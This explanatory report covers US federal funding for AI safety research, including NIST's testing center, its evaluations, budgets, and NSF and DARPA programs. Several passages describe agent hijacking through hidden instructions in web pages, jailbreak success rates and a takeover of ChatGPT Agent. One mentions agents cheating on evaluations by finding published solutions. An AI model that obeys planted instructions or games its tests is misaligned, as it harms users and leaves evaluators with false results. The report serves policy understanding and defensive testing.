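# US government funding for AI safety research and its coordination with allied cybersecurity initiatives

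## What is government AI safety research, and how does Washington pay for it?

AI safety research is research on making AI systems reliable, robust, understandable and controllable, and on measuring their dangerous capabilities. AI companies, universities and nonprofit groups do much of it. The US government does some in its own laboratories and pays outsiders to do more. No single agency runs this work, and Congress passes no single budget for it. The money comes through the National Science Foundation (NSF), the research arms of the defense, energy and intelligence agencies, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Much of the money is in large accounts whose names don't mention AI.

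### What the research is for

Reliability is the simplest aim. A model that reads chest X-rays well at the hospital where it was trained may do badly at another with a different scanner. Researchers measure how far its accuracy falls and try to build models that at least flag the images they cannot handle.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly when someone is trying to make it fail. A few stickers on a stop sign can lead an image classifier to label it a speed-limit sign. A newer kind of attack targets AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running code or sending email with limited human input. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the agent carries them out when it reads the page.

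Interpretability is the study of how models work internally. A modern model's behavior depends on billions of numbers set by training rather than on rules written by hand. To learn why a model gave an answer, a researcher has to look for the internal pattern behind it, switch that pattern off and see whether the answer changes. Researchers working on control plan for the possibility that this understanding will stay incomplete, for example by having a second program check each of an agent's actions before it takes effect.

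The government's most direct role in AI safety research is measuring dangerous capabilities. It does this through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might give a model an isolated copy of a company's network and count how many steps of a break-in it completes without help. NIST's AI testing center, CAISI, runs evaluations like this, and its assignment covers risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

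AI security overlaps with AI safety but is a separate field, concerned with protecting AI systems from attack and protecting other systems from attacks that use AI. Security work assumes an adversary. A medical chatbot that invents a drug dosage when nobody is attacking it is a safety failure, while the theft of a model from a company's servers is a security failure even if the model behaves well. Robustness belongs to both fields, which is one reason it is hard to separate safety spending from security spending in budget documents.

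"Trustworthy AI" is a broader term than "AI safety" or "AI security". NIST uses it in its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, to cover safety and security as well as privacy, accountability and fairness. A hiring model could be accurate and hard to hack but still mark down older applicants for no good reason. That model would not be trustworthy, though most AI safety researchers would not regard its bias as their problem.

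### Two statements of purpose

Congress set the legal framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of that year's defense authorization. According to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a hearing, Congress assigned the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to coordinate a national effort to keep the United States ahead in AI research. Congress also directed NSF to fund AI research and education and to set up a task force on a shared national pool of computing power and data, and it directed NIST to write the AI RMF. The Act lists leadership in *trustworthy* AI among its purposes, and that wording stays in the statute regardless of an administration's preferences.

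The Trump administration's counterpart is the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, which OSTP led. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan is a list of recommended policies and provides no funding, but it includes a fairly specific research agenda. The White House advised CAISI, NSF and the Pentagon's main research agency to prioritize interpretability, control and robustness, and advised NIST, CAISI, NSF and the Energy Department to build up national capacity for evaluations. It also wanted CAISI to lead in assessing the national security risks of frontier models (the most capable general models of the day).

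The official vocabulary changed between those two documents. President Biden's main executive order on AI, from October 2023, had "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title. President Trump's order of January 23, 2025 was about "removing barriers to American leadership". In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had founded in 2023, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Legislators have also adopted the newer vocabulary. H.R. 9363, a bill described in the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST.

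The technical research changed less than the new names suggest. Interpretability, control, robustness and evaluations are the core of AI safety research, whatever it is called, and the Action Plan includes all four. The losses were mostly in work on "trustworthy" AI, where the White House wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. Agencies now justify much of the relevant funding as security, standards or competitiveness, so a search for "safety" in recent budget documents will miss it.

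### Who pays

NIST does measurement research in its own laboratories, writes voluntary standards and guidance, and houses CAISSI. NSF pays for basic research outside medicine, mostly at universities, and in FY2024 it was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information science. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities for high-risk research for the military. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies. The Energy Department funds AI research, some of it classified, and oversees the national laboratories and their supercomputers. OSTP coordinates the others and has very little to spend, since Congress appropriated about $8 million for the whole office in FY2026.

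### From request to research

The federal fiscal year (FY) runs from October 1 to September 30 and takes its name from the year in which it ends. Work on each budget begins well before the fiscal year starts. NIST sends its plans to the Commerce Department, Commerce sends a combined version to the White House Office of Management and Budget, and the president sends Congress a budget request. The request has no legal force. For FY2026, the president requested $831.9 million for NIST, and Congress appropriated more than twice that.

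An authorization is a law that permits a program and may set a spending level, but it provides no money. The 2020 Act is an authorization, and H.R. 9363 would be another. Congress can also fund a program that has no authorization of its own. The Commerce Department created CAISSI administratively, and CAISSI received federal money while bills to establish such a center in law were still in committee.

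Congress funds NIST and NSF through the annual appropriations bill for Commerce, Justice, Science, and related agencies. President Trump signed the FY2026 bill on January 23, 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The one-paragraph passage on NIST's research account, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), does not mention AI. It provides $1,249,239,000, available until spent, and sets aside $405,331,366 of that for a list of named projects.

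In the explanatory statement published alongside the bill, the appropriations committees directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement science, with up to $10 million for expanding that work through CAISSI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have spent much less on the expansion and still complied.

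Section 4 of the act gives such a statement the same effect as the report of a House-Senate conference committee. Those reports are not ordinarily law, but agencies treat them as instructions because the same committees will write next year's bill. The list of named projects has a stronger legal basis, because the act itself refers to the table and makes its amounts binding. So a member of Congress who wins $1 million for a local university has a stronger legal claim to it than NIST's AI researchers have to their $55 million.

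Agencies then spend the money in one of three ways. They can do the research in-house, paying for federal scientists and their equipment, as NIST does in its laboratories. They can award grants for projects that outside researchers propose, leaving those researchers fairly free in how they pursue them, as NSF usually does. Or they can sign contracts for specified work and hold the supplier to milestones, as DARPA often does. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget proposed a rule that would substantially change how agencies award grants, and critics argue that it would let politics displace merit. Congress has temporarily blocked the rule through the stopgap law that funds the agencies.

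### Reading NIST's totals

NIST's appropriation rose 60 percent, from $1,156.9 million in FY2025 to $1,847.1 million in FY2026. The administration then requested $853.9 million for FY2027, a cut of more than half. Both comparisons are misleading for the same reason.

The reason is congressionally directed projects, better known as earmarks, which are funds that a member of Congress secures for a named recipient, often in the member's own state or district. They accounted for $663.2 million of NIST's FY2026 money, with $405.3 million in the research account and $257.9 million for construction. NIST passes this money on to the recipients. One example is $1,031,000 for an AI center at the University of Maryland, listed in the database behind Citizens Against Government Waste's *University of Maryland*. That money is in NIST's research account but pays for none of NIST's own AI research. FY2025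 had no directed projects because Congress funded the whole year with a continuing resolution, a law that extends existing funding.

NIST's budget officials list the projects separately. The table below combines, in millions of dollars, the figures from the *NIST Budget Update* they gave NIST's outside advisers in March (Gates and Szakal, 2026) with those from the June version (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

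| | Total | Directed projects | Total without them | NIST's laboratory programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 appropriation | 1,460.0 | 303.0 | 1,157.0 | 857.2 |
| FY2025 appropriation | 1,156.9 | 0 | 1,156.9 | 857.2 |
| FY2026 budget request | 831.9 | 0 | 831.9 | 707.2 |
| FY2026 appropriation | 1,847.1 | 663.2 | 1,183.9 | 843.9 |
| FY2027 budget request | 853.9 | 0 | 853.9 | 729.2 |
| FY2027 House committee bill | 1,299.8 | 274.6 | 1,025.2 | 725.4 |

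The last column matters most for AI safety research, and it barely changes. The year NIST's total rose by $690 million, funding for its laboratories fell by about $13 million. Apart from the projects, the only increase was $40 million for repairing and maintaining buildings. The proposed cut for FY2027 is also smaller without the projects, at about 28 percent, and the laboratories would lose about 14 percent. More than half of the 28 percent cut would come from ending a program that advises small manufacturers, which is unrelated to AI safety.

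AI is one of the few areas of NIST's work that the administration wants to expand. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists NIST's main AI line at $56.0 million enacted for FY2026 and $73.0 million requested for FY2027. Nearly all of the increase would go to CAISI. Even at $73.0 million, AI would take up only about a tenth of the laboratory budget.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST $446 million more than the president requested, but give its laboratories $4 million less. The extra money would go to directed projects and the manufacturing program.

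### Where FY2027 stands

FY2027 began on October 1, 2026 without a full-year appropriation for any agency, and a stopgap law is in force. When Congress cleared the stopgap on September 1, none of the year's 12 appropriations bills had passed both chambers, as Smith (2026) noted in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. Leaders of both parties had started early to avoid repeating the previous autumn's 43-day shutdown. President Trump signed the law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and it runs through December 11.

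The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) allows agencies to continue their FY2026 activities at the FY2026 rate. They must take "only the most limited funding action" that keeps existing work going, and they may not use the money to start or resume any project that had no funding in FY2026. For the Defense Department, including DARPA, this ban also applies to individual subprograms.

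Under the stopgap, AI safety programs that first appeared in the FY2027 request have to wait. CAISI had money in FY2026 and can keep working, but NIST cannot count on the extra $17 million for AI or the 34 new positions that were to come with it. The stopgap also delays proposed cuts. The administration asked for 55 percent less for NSF than Congress had appropriated for FY2026, but NSF operates at its FY2026 rate while the stopgap lasts.

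Congress will probably extend temporary funding again. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, told reporters in November that he heard nobody talking about finishing the full-year bills, only about a stopgap until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). On December 8, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Appropriations Committee introduced a stopgap that would last until March 19, 2027 and cover NIST, NSF and the Defense Department. The Senate was preparing a much larger package, and Smith (2026), in *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*, thought it unclear how the two chambers would agree. If the House date holds, new programs will have lost almost half the fiscal year before they can begin.

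## What does the federal AI testing center do, and what does it cost?

CAISI cannot order an American company to hand over a model, and it cannot block a release. Congressional appropriators allotted it up to $10 million for FY2026, little more than one percent of what NIST's laboratories received. Even so, the AI Action Plan assigns it much of the government's work on measuring frontier models.

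### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, two days after President Biden signed his main executive order on AI. Its job was to advance the science of AI safety and spread good practice among developers. It tested models before their release and drafted guidelines for developers on managing the risk that people misuse their models. The turn toward national security began before the change of administration, in November 2024, when the institute set up a task force with the defense, energy, homeland security and health departments to test models for national security risks.

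President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the administration left the institute out of the Paris AI summit the next month. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), published in late May, an early draft of the press release about the renaming kept the institute's responsibilities largely as they were and kept "safety" in the name. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In remarks quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and pledged that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

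Lutnick also wanted the center to keep commercial AI systems secure. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, found the statement somewhat contradictory because the center was to uphold national security standards without using them to limit innovators. Carvao thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation, and the center's tasks support this reading.

The third name came with a government-wide change in vocabulary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order makes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the preferred term in official documents and communications, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system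 that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, but in federal documents written since the order, "SI" usually means AI, including ordinary AI.

NIST's testing center was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), almost certainly between September 29 and October 12. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), published on October 12, uses the new name.

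### What the center's tasks are now

On its home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center describes itself as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. It lists six tasks:

- Write guidelines with the rest of NIST for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
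- Sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The focus is on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
- Assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
- Look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a developer or attacker can trigger later.
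- Work with the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods and on the evaluations themselves.
- Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

The 2026 renaming seems to have changed little in the center's tasks apart from the wording. The opening tasks that SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, reproduced in June 2025 are nearly identical to the current ones, with "AI" where NIST now writes "SI". The substantive change came earlier, when the center took its second name.

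Only part of the center's work is AI safety research. Evaluating dangerous capabilities clearly qualifies, as does some of the work on guidelines. Tracking China's progress is closer to intelligence analysis, and opposing foreign regulation is diplomacy. The tasks don't include everyday reliability, except where a failure also bears on security. The word "demonstrable" favors risks that a tester can show today over those that researchers expect from later models.

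### Agreements with developers

American companies run their most capable models on their own servers, so CAISI can test one before its release only if the company agrees.

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first two companies to sign formal agreements with the AI Safety Institute, on August 29, 2024. Under the agreements, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on research into how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute also planned to suggest possible safety improvements, which the companies were not required to make.

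Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of American developers with such agreements to at least five, including the makers of Claude, GPT and Gemini. For most of the time between the first agreements and these, the government had access to unreleased models from two companies.

The arrangement gives a developer expert testing, some of it informed by knowledge that only the government has. The developer may also gain the government as a customer, because CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI, according to NIST's list of the center's work. The White House added a separate voluntary testing framework under a June 2026 executive order and finalized the text in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White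 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

CAISI signs a different kind of contract, called a cooperative research and development agreement, with organizations that help it build tests. These agreements allow a federal laboratory and an outside partner to do research together. The center has one with Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI developers, and another with OpenMined, a nonprofit.

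### From access to results

Evaluators' access to a model limits what they can learn about it. If a company gives them the same access as its customers, they can see what the public will be able to do with the model while its safeguards are in place. To learn what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards, they need a version that refuses less. They can download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, without anybody's permission.

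The evaluators then have to set the model up to perform as well as it can. A model that can only write text will fail a hacking task that it might complete with a command line, a way to take notes and several attempts. Engineers call the software around the model its scaffolding. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that finding the most effective setup takes experimentation, so an evaluation takes much more than running a list of questions. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers gave it poor tools.

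For cybersecurity, the usual test is a set of "capture the flag" problems, each a small computer system with a deliberate flaw and a secret string of text that the model can reach only by exploiting the flaw. Success is easy to check, since the model either finds the string or doesn't. In December 2024 the AI Safety Institute published results for OpenAI's o1 on 40 such public problems. o1 solved 18 (45 percent), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35 percent). A different choice of 40 problems could easily have erased that four-problem lead.

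Biology is harder to test because it would be dangerous to have a model help make a pathogen. Evaluators use harmless stand-ins, such as questions about working with DNA sequences or finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. A good score shows that the model has relevant knowledge, but not whether that knowledge would get an untrained person through months of laboratory work.

Evaluators therefore most want to know the model's uplift, meaning how much it adds to what a person could do without it. If 10 out of 50 novices produce a workable plan for a laboratory procedure using only a search engine, and 20 out of 50 similar novices succeed when they also have the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Trials like this need volunteers, expert graders and far more time than a question set, which can run overnight. On November 24, 2026, CAISSI released draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best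 Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and it is taking comments until February 22, 2027. The government is still drafting its basic advice, which suggests that the methods are unsettled.

The best-documented recent test is in chemistry. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI, and CAISSI chose the subject. DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, all with both legitimate and harmful uses. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognize.

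Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such relationship. Even when a model recognized that a question might be dual-use, it usually answered. These results are useful evidence about safeguards but weaker evidence about uplift, because the exam doesn't measure what a novice could do with the answers.

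Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, deliberately or by accident. This also means outsiders have to take more of the results on trust.

Safeguards also need testing. In January 2025 the AI Safety Institute described experiments on agent hijacking, an attack that uses hidden instructions to control an AI agent. The agent, built on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. After testers designed new attacks for this model, the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time. Trying the attacks 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. Testing only the standard attacks, once each, would have made the agent seem far safer than it was.

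In 2025, CAISI staff examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and use a computer for its user. They found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Combining these with a hijacking attack let them take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

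Evaluators have to read what a model did during a test before they can trust its score. A model may pass by guessing repeatedly, or fail because the question was faulty. IFP notes that checking can mean reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning. CAISI's researchers have also written about agents that cheat on evaluations. For example, an agent with internet access might find a published solution to a hacking problem instead of solving it.

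The center's last step is to report its results. A developer needs the details of a vulnerability quickly and in private, and other agencies may need results that would be dangerous to publish. The public gets much narrower information. Every model named in NIST's list of the center's evaluations since June 2025 is Chinese.

### What the center found in Chinese models

The center published its first big comparison on September 30, 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Evaluators used 19 benchmarks, some public and others that the center had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

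The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. One of the American models also achieved similar results to DeepSeek across 13 performance benchmarks at an average cost 35 percent lower, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices.

The gap in security was much wider. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. When evaluators used a common jailbreak (wording that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse), R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for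 the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

The agent hijacking result matters more than the jailbreak result. Hijacking can harm anyone who uses the model. Jailbreak resistance matters less because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. They could do so even if DeepSeek had scored as well as the American models.

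All of those models are now obsolete, and later evaluations found stronger Chinese competitors. The center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Two months later, on June 16, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Its overall capability was near that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capability was near that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By release date, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cybersecurity, where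 the DeepSeek models of 2025 had done worst.

The center compares models across many tests by placing them on a single scale, where each 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 100 points ahead would have odds of about 1.8 to 1 and solve the task 64 percent of the time. A model 400 points ahead would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve it 91 percent of the time. Each model's score combines dozens of test results and depends on which tests are included, so "eight months behind" is an estimate with a margin of error. A model can also be further behind in one field than in another.

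The center described GLM-5.2's safeguards and security as mixed. NIST (2026) considered the model potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested, but warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

CAISI had no agreement to rely on here, and the weights were public before it finished its assessment, so Z.ai could not recall them. An assessment like this is mainly useful to people deciding whether to use the model and to officials who want to know how far ahead American companies are. Testing before release can do more, as it did in July 2026, when the center and its British counterpart examined the cyber capabilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*,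 2026).

### Why the budget figures differ

Published figures for the center's budget range from $10 million to $27 million. Most are correct but measure different things, and articles sometimes confuse them with NIST's larger totals for AI.

| Amount | Fiscal year and status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | FY2026 appropriation | The most NIST could use to expand its AI work through CAISSI |
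| About $15 million | FY2026, estimate by IFP | The $10 million plus part of a loan |
| About $11 million | FY2027 budget request | The center's existing base |
| $27 million | FY2027 budget request | The base plus the requested increase |
| $56.0 million | FY2026 appropriation | NIST's main AI line, including CAISSI |
| $73.0 million | FY2027 budget request | The same AI line |
| $173 million | FY2027 budget request | AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together |

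The $15 million figure comes from IFP, which counts about half of a $10 million loan toward FY2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements in federal agencies' technology, and was spread over FY2025 and FY2026. It dates from the time of the AI Safety Institute and had a narrower purpose, to develop evaluation tools and good practice for the government's own use of AI. Counting the loan makes sense for estimating what the center can spend, but it isn't part of a permanent budget because it covered only two fiscal years.

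Two different parts of the FY2027 request are each about $11 million. IFP describes the request as an $11 million base plus a $16 million expansion, while the House Science Committee's hearing paper divides the expansion into $11 million and $5 million. Both descriptions fit the $27 million total. The expansion is exactly $16.053 million, which leaves a base of about $10.95 million. NIST also requested $0.947 million in adjustments to its existing AI programs. Adding that to the $10 million for FY2026 gives the same base, so the $10 million and $11 million base figures probably describe the same program a year apart.

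If CAISSI received its full $10 million in FY2026, the request would raise its share of NIST's main AI budget line from 18 percent to 37 percent, and the rest of the line would stay at $46 million. NIST's AI work outside CAISSI includes centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, which NIST assigned to the Genesis Mission (NIST 2026), the administration's program for using AI in science.

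The $173 million would fund the whole Critical and Emerging Technology Measurement and Standards program, and well over half of it is for quantum technology and biotechnology. The administration wants to cut funding for those two areas by a combined $47 million and add $17 million for AI, so the program as a whole would shrink.

### What the increase would buy

About $11 million of the requested expansion would pay for more evaluations of American and foreign AI systems. Staff would measure the systems' performance and look for vulnerabilities and national security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research on frontier models and for publishing evaluations of them. The administration says this second part is meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values", which goes well beyond the cyber, biological and chemical risks among the center's tasks.

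IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, the 34 new positions in the request would cost about $12 million, leaving roughly $4 million of the expansion for computing, outside contractors and everything else. The positions are probably the most valuable part of the request, because much of the work in an evaluation is done by skilled people trying different setups and reading transcripts.

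NIST wrote the request before the spring 2026 releases of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which IFP considers a marked jump in AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks on its own. At $27 million, the center would be close to what IFP calls a "limited" version, which would cost $26 million a year. IFP estimates that carrying out all the center's tasks would cost $84 million. The limited center could run its core tests on new American and foreign models and write basic standards. It would have little capacity to help direct intelligence collection on foreign AI projects, and none to collaborate with DARPA.

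## What AI safety research do the science, defense and intelligence agencies fund?

NIST mostly tests AI systems that companies have already built, while other agencies pay universities and companies to research how to build safer systems or defend those in use. NSF funds this research mainly through grants, many of about $1 million or less. DARPA's best-known recent effort was a competition with $29.5 million in prizes. For several years, IARPA hid flaws in AI models to test whether anyone could detect them.

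### NSF's grants for safe machine learning

NSF's most direct program of AI safety research was probably Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. A "learning-enabled" system learns at least some of its behavior from data, like a self-driving car trained to recognize pedestrians. NSF published the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), in February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. It has since archived the call, though some of the research continues.

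In October 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million in awards to 11 projects, ExecutiveGov reported. The average was about $1 million per project.

Some of the funding for NSF's program on safe machine learning was private. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to researchers seeking ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems. Good Ventures, the foundation it advises, was also a partner in the program. Counting the whole program as federal spending therefore overstates what taxpayers paid.

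Several of the projects concern reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each result and learns which actions score well. The standard method favors actions with the best average score, even if they occasionally end in disaster. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The first always takes ten minutes. The second takes eight, but once in a thousand trips the robot falls down a staircase. Unless the penalty for falling is very large, the second route has the better average and the robot will learn to use it. One of the funded projects uses distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the range of possible results for each action. A designer can then have the robot reject any route whose worst outcomes are too severe.

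Another project, co-funded by NSF and Open Philanthropy, tests its methods on F1Tenth, a set of small self-driving cars with a matching simulator. The award of up to $400,000 runs until July 31, 2027, according to GrantEngine, a site that republishes grant notices. Small cars suit this research because crashes are cheap and because an engineer can write down exactly what a safe car must do, such as stay a certain distance from the wall. Nobody can yet write an equally exact rule for a chatbot that should explain chemistry without helping anyone make a weapon, so the program's results will probably carry over to robots and vehicles more easily than to frontier models.

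### Institutes and computing power

NSF also funds AI institutes, which are partnerships of several universities that typically receive about $20 million over five years. Two that it announced in May 2023 are relevant here, and both have funding until 2028 on their original schedules. The University of Maryland leads one on trustworthy AI in law and society, which NIST helps to fund. Its researchers study how to involve the people affected by an AI system in designing it, so much of their work falls under "trustworthy AI" in the broad sense. The University of California, Santa Barbara leads the other, which works on AI security by building AI agents that detect and respond to cyberattacks.

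The National AI Research Resource is meant to give researchers computing power that few university departments can afford. Studying how a large model works internally, for example, requires the model's parameters and enough specialized chips to run it many times. NSF opened a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and with companies that contribute computing time, models and data. A year earlier, the task force that Congress had requested in the 2020 Act estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The much smaller pilot supports AI research of every kind, so only some of its computing time goes to safety.

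### A smaller NSF

For FY2027 the administration requested $655.2 million for all of NSF's AI work, according to the House Science Committee. That is less than NSF planned to spend on AI in FY2025, the latest year available for comparison. The AI request is about a sixth of the $3.96 billion requested for the whole agency, which received $8.75 billion from Congress in FY2026. It has no separate line for safety. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, at $10.9 million, would have been less than 2 percent of it.

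NSF estimates that under the request it would fund 7 percent of the proposals it receives in competitions, down from 18 percent. The rejected proposals would include good ones, since even in 2021 NSF's director told Congress that the agency was funding only half of the proposals that deserved support. A low success rate also discourages people from applying, because a serious proposal takes weeks to write.

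Congress may well reject the cut, as it did for FY2026, when the administration requested about $3.9 billion. In April 2026, President Trump also dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF and approves its major awards. The seats were still empty in July.

### Robustness and guarantees at DARPA

DARPA funds AI safety research because an enemy will look for inputs that make a military system fail. Its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception program, which began in 2020, paid for defenses against inputs like a doctored stop sign. An attacker who knows how a defense works can often design a new input that gets around it, so researchers in the program built shared software for testing each defense against attacks designed specifically to defeat it.

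In 2025, DARPA announced a newer program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, to take this testing out of the laboratory by building a team that attacks AI-enabled military systems as an enemy would. A drone's vision system may work perfectly on stored photographs but fail when someone puts a printed pattern on a vehicle or interferes with the drone's radio link.

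Other DARPA programs seek mathematical guarantees, which are stronger than good test results. A classifier might correctly label a picture of a stop sign after each of a million tiny changes and still be fooled by the next one. A guarantee covers every change up to a certain size. One way to get it is to let each pixel vary within a narrow range, calculate the range of values the network's first layer could output, and carry those ranges through the remaining layers. If "stop sign" has the highest score across the whole final range, no change of that size can alter the label.

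The ranges usually get wider at every layer. In a large network they often become so wide that the calculation can't show whether the network is robust, even if it is. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, which began in 2017, sought guarantees for machines such as aircraft and vehicles that rely on learned components. AI Quantified, which DARPA opened to proposals in 2024, seeks mathematics that can predict what an AI model will and won't be able to do.

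### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, an AI security research competition, from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the government's agency for high-risk health research. Competitors built AI systems that find and repair flaws in ordinary software without human help. The prizes totaled $29.5 million, according to DARPA (2024).

Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the competition using the teams' code, the organizers' database and discussions with everyone involved. Several of these researchers worked at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, though the paper describes the winner's failures too.

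The organizers took 24 open-source programs written in C or Java, including image libraries and medical software, and planted 63 flaws in them. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on old bugs, so that the answers couldn't have been in a language model's training data. Of the 48 scored challenges, 16 required a system to search a whole program and 32 required it to examine a recent change to the code. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

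A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw, up to six for a patch that fixed it, and up to one for judging whether a security warning was genuine. It could earn up to seven points for correctly linking everything it had found about one flaw, or lose up to seven for linking things wrongly. Points shrank with time, and teams also lost points for mistakes. A team that was right half the time on a challenge lost 6 percent of its points there.

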